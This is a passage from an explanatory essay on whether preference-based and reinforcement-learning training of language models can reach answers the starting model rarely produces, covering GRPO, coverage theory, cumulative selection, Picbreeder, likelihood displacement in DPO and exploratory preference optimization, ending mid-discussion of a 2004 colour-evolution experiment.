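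Annotators who rank 10,000 sets of four candidate answers see 40,000 answers. The accurate answer appears about 4,000 times. The one that puts the deadline first has a probability of one in 10,000, so it should appear about four times. Even if annotators ranked it first every time, it would win only about 12 of the 60,000 pairs that their rankings yield. With 20 candidates per prompt, as in StepFun's audio project, it should still appear only about 20 times.

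The optimum at β = 0.25 gives this answer 72% of the probability, but only if the reward model scores the answer three points above the vague summary. People have supplied almost no direct evidence for such a score.

### When every sample fails

A similar problem affects the reinforcement learning step, even when the reward is exact. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training on mathematics and code, samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the rest. As Yue and colleagues give the formula, the advantage of answer *i* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

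$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. Training therefore strongly raises the probability of a rare correct answer.

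If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so software usually adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) explains. Every advantage is then zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model's parameters. The same happens when all eight are right. With a success rate of one in 10,000, only about one group in 1,250 would contain a correct answer.

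*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of problems that a model almost never solves the "dead zone". Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of that project's hard problems within 16 attempts. *EP-GRPO* (2026) notes that groups with equal rewards are especially common early in training and on very difficult tasks. Across training checkpoints in *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), performance tended to be lower when a larger share of problems had no correct sample (a correlation of −0.86). Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a model that fails whole groups of attempts is already performing badly.

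One remedy, dynamic sampling, detects groups with equal rewards and resamples them. This avoids wasted updates, but a model that almost never solves a problem will usually fail the new attempts too. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead changes the scoring, giving each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, whatever the rest of the group did. A group of failures then produces a gradient that makes the sampled wrong answers less likely. The paper proves that this slightly raises the chance of success on average, provided that chance is above zero and depends on the parameters being trained. But when success is very rare, a small change in the parameters changes its probability very little.

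Human preferences rarely produce exact ties, because a person can usually say which of two poor answers is less bad, and a reward model scores them slightly differently. Training on preferences therefore keeps changing the model when every answer is wrong, where right-or-wrong rewards would give it nothing to learn from. But if all four explanations of the landlord's letter omit the deadline, the choice among them depends on something else, such as tone or length, and training shifts the model toward the preferred tone or length.

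### Support and coverage

The zero in the table illustrates a limit of support, while the one-in-10,000 answer illustrates a limit of coverage, which is how much probability the model gives to good answers and therefore how often sampling finds one.

A language model's support excludes almost nothing. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities, normally gives every token a probability above zero. The model can therefore in principle produce any finite text that the generation rules allow. Yue and colleagues concede that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would form a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. So, strictly speaking, the fourth answer in the table should have a tiny probability instead of zero.

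An answer can have a probability of exactly zero when developers restrict sampling. Both teams used top-p sampling at 0.95 in evaluations. At each step, this setting keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95% and discards the rest, so an answer that needs a discarded token can't appear. Simple statistical models can also assign zero. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that estimates a single yes-or-no frequency. If an event happens on average once in 1,000 cases, a dataset of 1,000 cases has about a 37% chance of missing it, and the model that best fits a dataset without the event gives it a probability of zero.

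Coverage is a much more serious limit. A 20-token text has a probability of about one in 10,000 even if the model gives each token a 63% probability, and most useful answers are far longer. But many wordings can be equally good, so the relevant probability is their total. Wu and colleagues call a question accessible to a model if the total probability of all correct answers exceeds some threshold.

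Experiments can't distinguish a very low probability from zero. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails a question 8,192 times in a row, one can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about one in 2,700.

Reweighting alone can raise an answer's probability far past such a threshold. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, Wu and colleagues show that the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If correct answers start with a combined probability of one in 1,000 and β is 0.1, the optimum raises it to about 96%. Someone who defines a model's abilities by its support will say that it already had the answer, but a user who asked 20 times before training and never saw the answer could reasonably call it new.

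### What theory proves about the starting model

Best-of-N sampling involves choosing and no learning. Software draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward, as in Meta's selection of fine-tuning answers for Llama 3. Chen and colleagues describe the starting model's part in this with a quantity they call the coverage profile. Let π be a model that does the task well, for comparison, and let π̂ be the starting model. Then

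$$\text{Cov}_N = P_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\hat{\pi}(y)} \ge N\right]$$

Coverage is measured by the share of the good model's answers that are at least N times less likely under the starting model. Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N with roughly N samples falls short of the good model by this share, up to constant factors. Good coverage, meaning a small share, is therefore necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed.

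If the good model always puts the tenant's deadline first, its answer is 10,000 times less likely under the starting model. A thousand samples from the starting model have about a 10% chance of containing that answer, 10,000 have about a 63% chance, and 30,000 have about a 95% chance.

In their main results, Chen and colleagues prove that training a model to predict the next token tends to give it good coverage of whatever its training data cover. They assume that some model of the kind being trained could match the data's distribution exactly, and that the data already include good answers to the task reasonably often. For reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary" and that the question is less well understood.

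Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, do analyse learning. They count two costs separately, the number of answers an algorithm samples and the number for which it asks for a reward. Their coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the optimal model raises any answer's probability above the reference model's:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

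Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*. In the tenant example, the coefficient is about 240 at β = 0.5 and 7,200 at β = 0.25. If rewards range from 0 to a maximum R, it cannot exceed exp(R/β).

Foster and colleagues prove that, on some problems, an algorithm must either obtain rewards for at least an eighth of all possible answers, which is infeasible for text, or sample a number of answers that grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling set by β and the number of parameters. The proof uses problems where one excellent answer is hidden among many poor ones. The algorithm can search blindly for parameters that make this answer likely, or it can sample from the starting model until the answer appears. The bound still holds if the algorithm may sample from any model in the family it is training, so it also applies to methods that update the model as they sample.

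This is a worst-case result for a simplified family of models, roughly equivalent to language models in which training changes only the last layer. It assumes that the family contains the optimal model. The search may be far easier on ordinary tasks, where good answers share features with common ones.

The number of reward judgements doesn't have to grow with the coverage coefficient. Online DPO, which collects judgements on whatever pairs the current model produces, can need many more when coverage is poor. Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that first draws many pairs from the reference model but collects reward judgements only on those whose features differ from the pairs already judged. Poor coverage still increases the number of samples needed, but not the number of judgements. The researchers note that the method extends to preferences between two answers,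 so in principle software can do the long search and people need to judge only a small selection.

Coverage can also be much better for parts of an answer than for the whole. Suppose an answer takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It then produces the whole answer about once in a million attempts. Foster and colleagues prove that if an algorithm can return to a partly written answer and continue it differently, the number of samples it needs depends on coverage at each step. To prove this, they must assume that the optimal model can also be written in the same simplified form, token by token.

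### Gains on some problems and losses on others

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning also makes some correct answers the model can already produce less likely. With a right-or-wrong reward, the formula for a single prompt never lowers the probability of a correct answer. But the same model answers every prompt and uses the same habits of reasoning on many of them, so training on one prompt could make correct answers to another less likely.

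Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), models this mathematically. In Liu's model, training changes how often a language model uses each of several strategies, following the same exponential formula as before, but the strategies are shared across all prompts. Suppose algebra is the only way to solve three problems and geometry the only way to solve a fourth, and the model uses each strategy half the time. It then solves 50% of the problems at the first attempt. Training favours algebra because it succeeds more often. If the model then uses algebra 90% of the time, first-attempt success rises to 70%, but the chance of solving the geometry problem falls from 50% to 10%. With three attempts per problem, the original model solves 88% on average and the trained one 82%.

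Liu proves that whenever each strategy is the only one that solves some of the problems, every gain in first-attempt success lowers the success rate on at least one problem. Liu concludes that "Reinforcement cannot widen the reasoning frontier; it can only move along it", but also identifies exceptions. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it without loss. The result can also fail when each strategy is the best at something, because a strategy that is nearly as good everywhere can replace the specialists. If a strategy with a high overall success rate can also solve the hardest problems, the original model need not overtake the trained one when both get many attempts.

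Liu's model starts with a fixed list of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem, and lets training change only how often the language model uses them. This setup cannot represent training that improves a strategy or combines two into a third. The theorem shows what is lost if training only reweights strategies, but it assumes the disputed claim that training does nothing else.

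Zhao and colleagues tested what happens in practice with small models of 150 million and one billion parameters, which they pretrained from scratch on known data. The data included solutions to mathematics problems in three recognisable formats, two using code and one using ordinary language. Reinforcement learning soon made the models give nearly all their answers in a single format. With a stronger KL penalty, the models still gave some answers in a second format, as the formula predicts.

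Other results don't fit the formula. Two of the small models began with similar mixes of formats, and TinyGSM was the less common but more accurate format in both. One model went on to use TinyGSM almost exclusively. The other, which had seen twice as much of the rival format in pretraining, switched almost entirely to that format and ended up less accurate. Exact reweighting would have given the two models similar outcomes, with each format appearing in proportion to its share of the correct answers. Zhao and colleagues also found that the models refined their answers within the dominant format, and that training on easier questions could improve performance on harder ones. Their evidence supports the idea that training amplifies existing patterns, but it doesn't show that training only rescales a fixed list of answers.

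### A fixed reference and unseen answers

The formula describes training against one reference model, but developers often replace that model. Anthropic and Meta both trained in repeated rounds, and the ProRL recipe, which Wu and colleagues studied, periodically resets the reference model during training. If the trained model becomes the new reference and the rewards stay the same, two rounds at β = 0.5 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.25. But the rewards may change, because each round changes which answers people and reward models evaluate. An answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero through any number of rounds, but language models almost never assign that probability.

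The calculation about 10,000 candidate sets also ignores the reward model's ability to generalise from people's choices about some answers to other answers. Suppose annotators often prefer accurate explanations that mention the deadline early to ones that mention it late. The reward model may then give a high score to an explanation that opens with the deadline, even if no annotator saw one. Software could draw a million samples, about 100 of which would be that answer, and use the reward model to pick them out.

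The language model generalises too. Each update changes parameters that affect many answers, including answers that nobody sampled. Korbak and colleagues note that a language model of a given design may not even be able to represent the exact optimal distribution, since its parameters don't let it adjust every answer separately.

Foster and colleagues' own theory depends on this kind of generalisation. They assume that differences in reward follow a fixed rule based on features of the answers, so judgements about common answers also indicate how good rare ones are. This lets SpannerSampling work with few judgements even when coverage is poor. Their lower bound still applies to the number of samples, because an algorithm has to find a rare answer before it can use it.

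## The case that repeated choosing finds what nobody proposed

An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 is hard to find if every sample comes from the starting model. But developers can train in rounds, and after each round they sample from a model that has already shifted towards the answers people chose. On the opposing view, these shifts add up, so people can lead a model, just by choosing among its outputs, to answers it would almost never have given at the start. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) go further in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, arguing that because recognising a new idea is usually easier than having one, a language model that keeps proposing answers and collecting judgements "could gradually push beyond the boundary of human capabilities".

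### Cumulative selection

Dawkins wrote Biomorphs to demonstrate cumulative selection, in which each round of choices starts from the winner of the last. To estimate how much this can achieve, suppose the quality of an answer is a single number, and a proposer draws answers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In each round it draws two answers, a person picks the better one, and the winner becomes the centre of the curve for the next round.

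The better of two such draws lies on average 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard deviations above the centre. Reaching a point ten standard deviations above the start therefore takes about 18 rounds, or 36 draws. A single draw from the original curve has only about a 10⁻²³ chance of landing that high, so no feasible number of draws from that curve would find such an answer.

The formula for the best balance between reward and penalty is consistent with this. If an answer's reward equals its position on the line, multiplying the normal curve by the exponential of the reward over β moves the centre up by 1/β without changing the width. One round at β = 0.1 therefore has its optimum at 10, as do ten rounds at β = 1 if each trained model becomes the next reference. But in the single round, the reward model must learn what is good near 10 from samples that almost never exceed 4, whereas over ten rounds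 the samples approach 10 gradually and people can judge them along the way.

Progress continues only if the curve stays wide. Suppose the proposer instead draws a large batch of pairs in each round and matches both the average and the spread of the winners. The winners vary less than the original draws, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 1/π), or about 0.83. Each round therefore gains only about 0.83 times as much as the one before, and the total gain never exceeds about 3.2.

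| Rounds | Progress with a constant spread | Progress with the spread refitted to the winners | Remaining spread after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 10.2 | 3.1 | 0.03 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.2 | 0 |

Language models can behave in either way. Zhao and colleagues' small models soon gave nearly all their answers in one format, so the spread of answers shrank, as in the third column. A KL penalty counteracts this. Developers can also add new prompts or raise the sampling temperature, which makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often.

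The same arithmetic applies to the tenant's answer that opens with the deadline. Suppose one answer in 100 mentions the deadline anywhere, and one in 100 of those opens with it, so one answer in 10,000 opens with the deadline. When annotators rank 10,000 sets of four, about 400 of the 40,000 answers mention the deadline, and annotators can favour them. If training then makes the model mention the deadline almost every time, and one mention in 100 still comes first, about 400 of the next 40,000 answers open with it, up from about four in the first 40,000. This works because annotators prefer a late mention to none. If a partial improvement looks no better than no improvement, annotators have no reason to choose it, and the model still has to produce the one-in-10,000 answer before they can favour it.

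### A backflip from 900 choices

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used repeated human choices to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. Nobody showed the robot a backflip or wrote a formula to score one. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, called a tie or declined to compare them. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

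People made their choices while the policy was training. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from a policy with random parameters, and the rest came from the robot's policy as it improved. Software selected the pairs of clips to show from a pool ten times as large, picking those on which three separately trained reward models disagreed most. People's choices on those pairs were expected to be more informative, but on some tasks this selection made results worse.

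The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it, on tasks whose true score they knew. The reward model then captured only part of the true goal, because the comparisons did not cover the situations that the policy reached as it improved. Some agents trained this way on the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies.

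The evidence for the backflip is informal. The researchers did the choosing themselves and presented the result as a video instead of measuring it. On eight robotics tasks with a known score, training on about 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. In the game Q\*bert, an agent trained on real people's choices failed to get past the first level.

### Summaries that people preferred to human-written ones

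OpenAI then applied the method to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Their reward model learned from which summary labelers chose in each of about 64,000 pairs. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

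The new models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of the difference. After correcting for length, the researchers found that people still preferred summaries from a larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time. Labelers also gave 45% of that model's summaries a perfect overall score, compared with 23% of the human-written ones.

The models surpassed the human examples, but people contributed more than their choices. Training started from a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries, and labelers also compared those summaries with other candidates. The summaries were written by the people who wrote the posts, not by professional writers. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, so they could not test whether better examples would have taught the model as much.

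Two years later, OpenAI used nearly the same recipe for InstructGPT, on many kinds of requests. Current models summarise far harder texts than Reddit posts. Researchers still cite the two experiments as the origin of the method, but newer work on the same question is mostly about how to pick candidates so that the model learns more from each human choice.

### Picbreeder and images that nobody planned

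Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, had no goal set in advance, unlike the robot and summary projects. Visitors chose among 15 images at a time, as Biomorphs users chose among figures, and could publish the result for others to continue. A small neural network drew each image. Mutation could add parts to the network, so the range of possible images could grow, as it did in Sims's system.

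Picbreeder's users had published more than 10,000 images, according to *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017). Nearly all the images that the site's networks can draw are uninterpretable blobs, according to *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), yet users found thousands of interesting ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, was breeding images from one that looked like an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like a car's wheels. He had not been trying to make a car, and no earlier user could have known that the face would lead to one.

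*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes an attempt to recreate two of the site's best-known images, a skull and a butterfly, with the same evolutionary algorithm. Software made the choices instead of people, selecting for likeness to the target, but it never reached either image. The ancestors of a good image may look nothing like it, so selecting for likeness can discard them.

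Picbreeder therefore shows that choices alone can produce something nobody planned, but not that they can produce a particular answer someone wants. During reinforcement learning, a reward model applies one fixed standard, like the software that searched for the skull. People comparing a model's latest outputs can instead favour an improvement nobody had in mind when the project began.

The result also depends on who chooses. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models, which take images as well as text, as the choosers (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). In Kosorukoff's terms, this changed the chooser from human to computer (CH to CC) and kept the same proposer. The models often published dozens of near-copies of one form. Replacing a quarter of their choices with random ones raised a measure of the variety of subjects from 0.696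 to 0.717. The archive bred by people scored 0.730, and entirely random choices scored 0.692. Developers who replace human judges with models may therefore lose some of the variety that further progress depends on.

People have also steered a generator that had already learned from data, which is closer to RLHF. In *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (2024), participants preferred the evolved images to random ones like those of the first generation 60% of the time, modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

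### How choices affect answers that nobody has seen

A Picbreeder user has to look at every image to judge it, whereas a reward model can score answers that nobody compared. Stiennon and colleagues tested the accuracy of such scores by asking labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checking whether their reward models scored the edited versions higher. The larger model did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred the edits. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

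Although the reward model was trained only on Reddit summaries, it agreed with labelers on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, almost as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). But it was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. These tests used text not very different from the training data, and strong optimisation can exploit errors like the length bias.

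Training also changes the language model's probabilities for unseen answers. A model that learns to put deadlines first in replies about letters may do the same in replies about invoices, and training could perhaps let it combine skills it had used only separately. But DPO trains on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can succeed even if both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which may be worse than either.

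Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words that gained most, although it was neither the preferred nor the rejected answer.

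This happens because a model scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's vector, a list of numbers, and another vector that represents the text so far. A DPO update moves the second vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose the chosen token is "No", with vector (1, 0), the rejected token is "Never", with vector (1.2, 1), and a third token, "Yes", has vector (−1, 0). The chosen vector minus the rejected one is (−0.2, −1). Moving the text's vector by that amount changes the score of "No" by −0.2, that of "Never" by −1.24 and that of "Yes" by +0.2. "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both.

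The effect also appears with longer answers. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful replies. The researchers prevented this by removing pairs whose answers had very similar internal representations. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found a similar fall in the probability of both chosen and rejected answers on data that the model had not trained on.

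Researchers still disagree about what causes displacement and how to fix it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to such methods not fully accounting for unseen answers, and adds a term to the training objective to correct this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with other measures of distance. It proves that a certain condition on the measure is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient. The problem matters most where few answers are right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

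Displacement shows that choices between two answers can greatly change the probability of a third. This supports the view that choosing does more than rescale the answers on offer, but it also shows that the person choosing doesn't control where the probability goes. Further rounds can help, because if "Yes" becomes common, it will appear among the next candidates and people can reject it.

### Deliberate exploration

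Some researchers design each round so that people see answers the model would not otherwise have offered. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that training on a fixed set of comparisons can guarantee the best model only if the comparisons are spread across all possible prompts and answers, which is impossible for text. They therefore have the current model write new answers, collect preferences between them, retrain with DPO and repeat, always keeping the original model as the reference. One version adds a second model, a variant of the main one, for exploration. After this kind of training, a seven-billion-parameter model won 34.79% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers, and beat many larger models.

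Sampling from the latest model may still never turn up a rare good answer. Xie and colleagues prove this for online DPO by constructing a case with only two possible answers, one of them good but very rare under the starting model. With a probability that doesn't shrink as β does, online DPO remains clearly short of the best result for at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

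Their own method, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), compares one answer from the current model with one from the reference model and adds a bonus term to DPO. The next model is the one that minimises

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i) \;-\; \sum_{(y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

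where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is the Bradley-Terry curve. The second sum is ordinary DPO over all comparisons so far, with *y*⁺ the chosen answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. The first sum is the bonus. Each *ỹ* is an answer that the reference model wrote, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Minimising the first sum makes these familiar answers less probable, so the model has to put more probability on others, including some that nobody has judged. If people like the new answers, the model has found something better. If they don't, the new comparisons pull its probability back.

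Xie and colleagues call this optimism, because the model acts as if untested answers might be good until comparisons show otherwise. They prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs depends on a quantity called coverability instead of on the starting model's coverage:

$$C = \min_{\mu} \max_{y,\,\pi} \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

Here π can be any model the training could produce, and μ is the way of sampling answers that best covers all those models. In the two-answer case, a coin flip gives each answer a probability of one half, so C is at most 2, even if the starting model gives the good answer only once in a million attempts.

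The theorem still doesn't cover answers with zero probability. It assumes that every model in the family gives each answer a probability between a fixed fraction and a fixed multiple of its reference probability. Xie and colleagues describe XPO as able to explore outside the starting model's support, but this assumption rules out answers that the starting model can't give at all. The theorem does show that learning need not take a large number of comparisons when coverage is poor.

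XPO's theorem counts comparisons, not computation, and assumes that software can find the model that exactly minimises the formula. It therefore need not contradict the lower bound of Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, under which poor coverage makes some problems very hard. Because of the bonus term, an optimiser may get stuck before reaching the best solution, and Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as β shrinks. The difficulty of finding a rare answer may therefore shift from collecting comparisons to computation.

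Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, found a different weakness. Comparing each new answer with one from the reference model teaches little if the reference model usually answers poorly. Suppose its usual answer has a reward of 0 and two rare answers have rewards of 10 and 8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the usual answer beats the first rare one about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second about once in 3,000. Both rare answers would almost always win, so these comparisons would barely show which was better. In a direct comparison, the better one would win 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove that sampling from the reference model in this way can remain inefficient for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. XPO's guarantee also contains such an exponential factor. Li and Yan propose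 comparing the newest model's answer with one from the previous round's model, and prove a better guarantee for problems with a fixed list of answers. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) continues this line of work with a new exploration bonus.

XPO's experiment is much weaker evidence than its theorem. Xie and colleagues trained one model with eight billion parameters for three rounds, using preferences from another model rather than from people. On AlpacaEval 2, XPO scored 29.35 and the same procedure without the bonus scored 27.33. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. The researchers warn that changing only the random seed can move such scores by three to four points, which is more than either gain.

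### Random movements and repeated sentences

A sceptic can object that the backflip is weak evidence about language models. A robot with random parameters tries many different movements, and Christiano and colleagues added a small bonus for staying unpredictable. A trained language model strongly favours certain answers, so it may write the same one several times in slightly different words.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether a comment about the water in fruit and vegetables was positive or negative, and sampled 16 answers. One pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and choosing between them gives no information about which judgement is correct. The 16 answers also included "positive" and "Neutral.", which disagree.

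Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, looks for pairs of the second kind. It uses 100 small variations on a reward model and shows the judge the two answers on which the variations' predictions differ most, the same selection rule as in the robot experiments. When the model was also updated after every 64 choices, the method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what training on a fixed dataset achieved with 200,000. A reward model trained on human feedback simulated those choices. The researchers extrapolated from their results to estimate a thousandfold gain at a million choices.

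Part of the objection therefore concerns which samples people see, and better selection can fix that part unless all 16 answers agree. More randomness like the robot's would not solve this either, because a random joint movement is still a movement, while a string of random tokens is almost always gibberish. Asghari and colleagues drew each token from the five most likely, which keeps the text readable but excludes any answer that needs a less likely token, at least until training changes which five are most likely. Their test measured how often a judge preferred the new answers, not whether the starting model could have written them.

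A more important difference between the two cases may be whether a person can recognize partial progress. Someone who wants a backflip can prefer a higher jump or a half-turn long before the robot completes a flip. An explanation of a letter can also improve by degrees. But two failed proofs may look equally wrong to a reader even when one is a single step from working, and then the reader's choice doesn't guide the training toward a working proof.

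## The case for letting people write, edit and explain

Supporters of a third view argue that people know more than a click can convey, so developers should also let them write answers, edit them or explain what is wrong. This argument doesn't depend on whether there is a hard limit to what a model can learn from rankings. A reader who can't tell which of two failed proofs is closer to working may still know what is missing from both. A housing lawyer who reads four explanations of the tenant's letter may know that the notice is invalid, even though none of them includes this. A lawyer who can only rank the explanations can't pass that knowledge on.

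### How much a choice can carry

In information theory, a message that picks out one of *n* equally likely possibilities carries log₂ *n* bits, so a choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so a full ranking of them carries at most 4.6 bits. Nine answers, the most that InstructGPT's labelers ranked at once, have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits.

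Real choices usually carry less. If one answer leads by two points on the Bradley-Terry scale, it wins 88% of the time, and learning the result yields only about 0.53 bits on average. Mistakes reduce the figure too. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 72.6% of the time. Suppose every pair has a truly better answer, equally likely to be either one, and each labeler independently picks it with the same probability *p*. Agreement of 72.6% then implies that *p* is about 0.84, and one choice carries

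$$1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.36 \text{ bits}$$

about which answer is better.

The explanation that opens with the tenant's deadline had a probability of one in 10,000, so singling it out takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Fourteen perfectly designed yes-or-no questions would be enough, but annotators can only compare the pairs the model samples. Someone who can write "put the deadline first" identifies the answer in four words. People who write corrections can also describe an answer that appeared in no sample, such as the explanation that the notice is invalid.

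Counting the bits in a text overstates its value, though. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 200-token correction could carry more than 3,000. But most of those tokens follow from grammar or repeat the draft, and carry no information about what the person prefers.

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) calculate how much the kind of feedback can affect the difficulty of learning. In one of their examples, a learner has to find a hidden solution of *L* steps, with *k* possibilities for each step, like the digits of a combination lock. They measure difficulty as roughly the longest series of attempts in which each attempt can still reveal something about the reward that earlier feedback did not settle.

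| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows no faster than | Six steps, ten possibilities each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | *k* to the power *L* | 1,000,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | *k* × *L* | 60 |
| The correct version of the first wrong step | *L* | 6 |
| The whole correct solution | A constant | 1 |

The last column leaves out constant factors. The theory also assumes that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback is right on average.

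The gap between the first two rows is huge only because the reward is all or nothing. A person who could see which of two attempts gets further before its first mistake could lead the learner forward one step at a time just by choosing between them, which would put choosing roughly level with the second row. A correction still saves a further factor of *k*, which is ten for a digit on a lock but enormous for a sentence in a proof.

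### Writing, editing and merging

Each of Kosorukoff's three ways to propose corresponds to something an annotator could do with a model's answers.

| The person's contribution | Genetic operator | Example with the tenant's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an answer | Adding a new individual | A lawyer explains from scratch why the notice is invalid |
| Editing an answer | Mutation | An annotator moves the deadline to the first sentence |
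| Merging answers | Recombination | An annotator joins one answer's deadline to another's list of next steps |

Some pipelines already collect the first two, as when Llama 3's annotators edited the answers they preferred. Merging gets less attention, although it would use answers that a ranking discards. Suppose two good features each appear independently in one answer in 100. In a set of 20 answers, the expected number with both features is 20/10,000, or 0.002. The expected number of ways to take the first feature from one answer and the second from another is 20 × 19/10,000, or 0.038, 19 times as high. A person who only ranks can't combine two such answers and has to put one above the other.

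The table has no operator for explaining. Someone who writes "this leaves out the deadline" proposes a criterion but doesn't write the new answer. Software in 2000 couldn't act on such a comment, but a language model can.

### Ten people and a search for white

In 2004, Cheng and Kosorukoff tested whether people reach a goal faster if they can alter candidates as well as select them. They asked ten people, none with a background in evolutionary computation, to steer a set of colours towards white. The program stored each colour as 24 bits, eight each for red, green and blue, so pure white was 24 ones. This made the task a one-max problem in which people judged the candidates by eye instead of a fitness function scoring them.

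Each generation showed 16 colours, and users clicked the ones they liked. Those colours had a 90% chance of reproducing, compared with 10% for the rest. In the second version, every colour also had a slider. If the colour came from two parents, the slider moved the point where the program had joined their strings of bits. If it came from a mutation, the slider shifted the pattern of flipped bits left or right. Users could see what each movement did to the colour, but they couldn't directly ask for a lighter one.

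Cheng and Kosorukoff deliberately kept the sliders weak. With controls for brightness or for mixing colours like paint, users might have finished in one or two rounds, which would have left little to compare.

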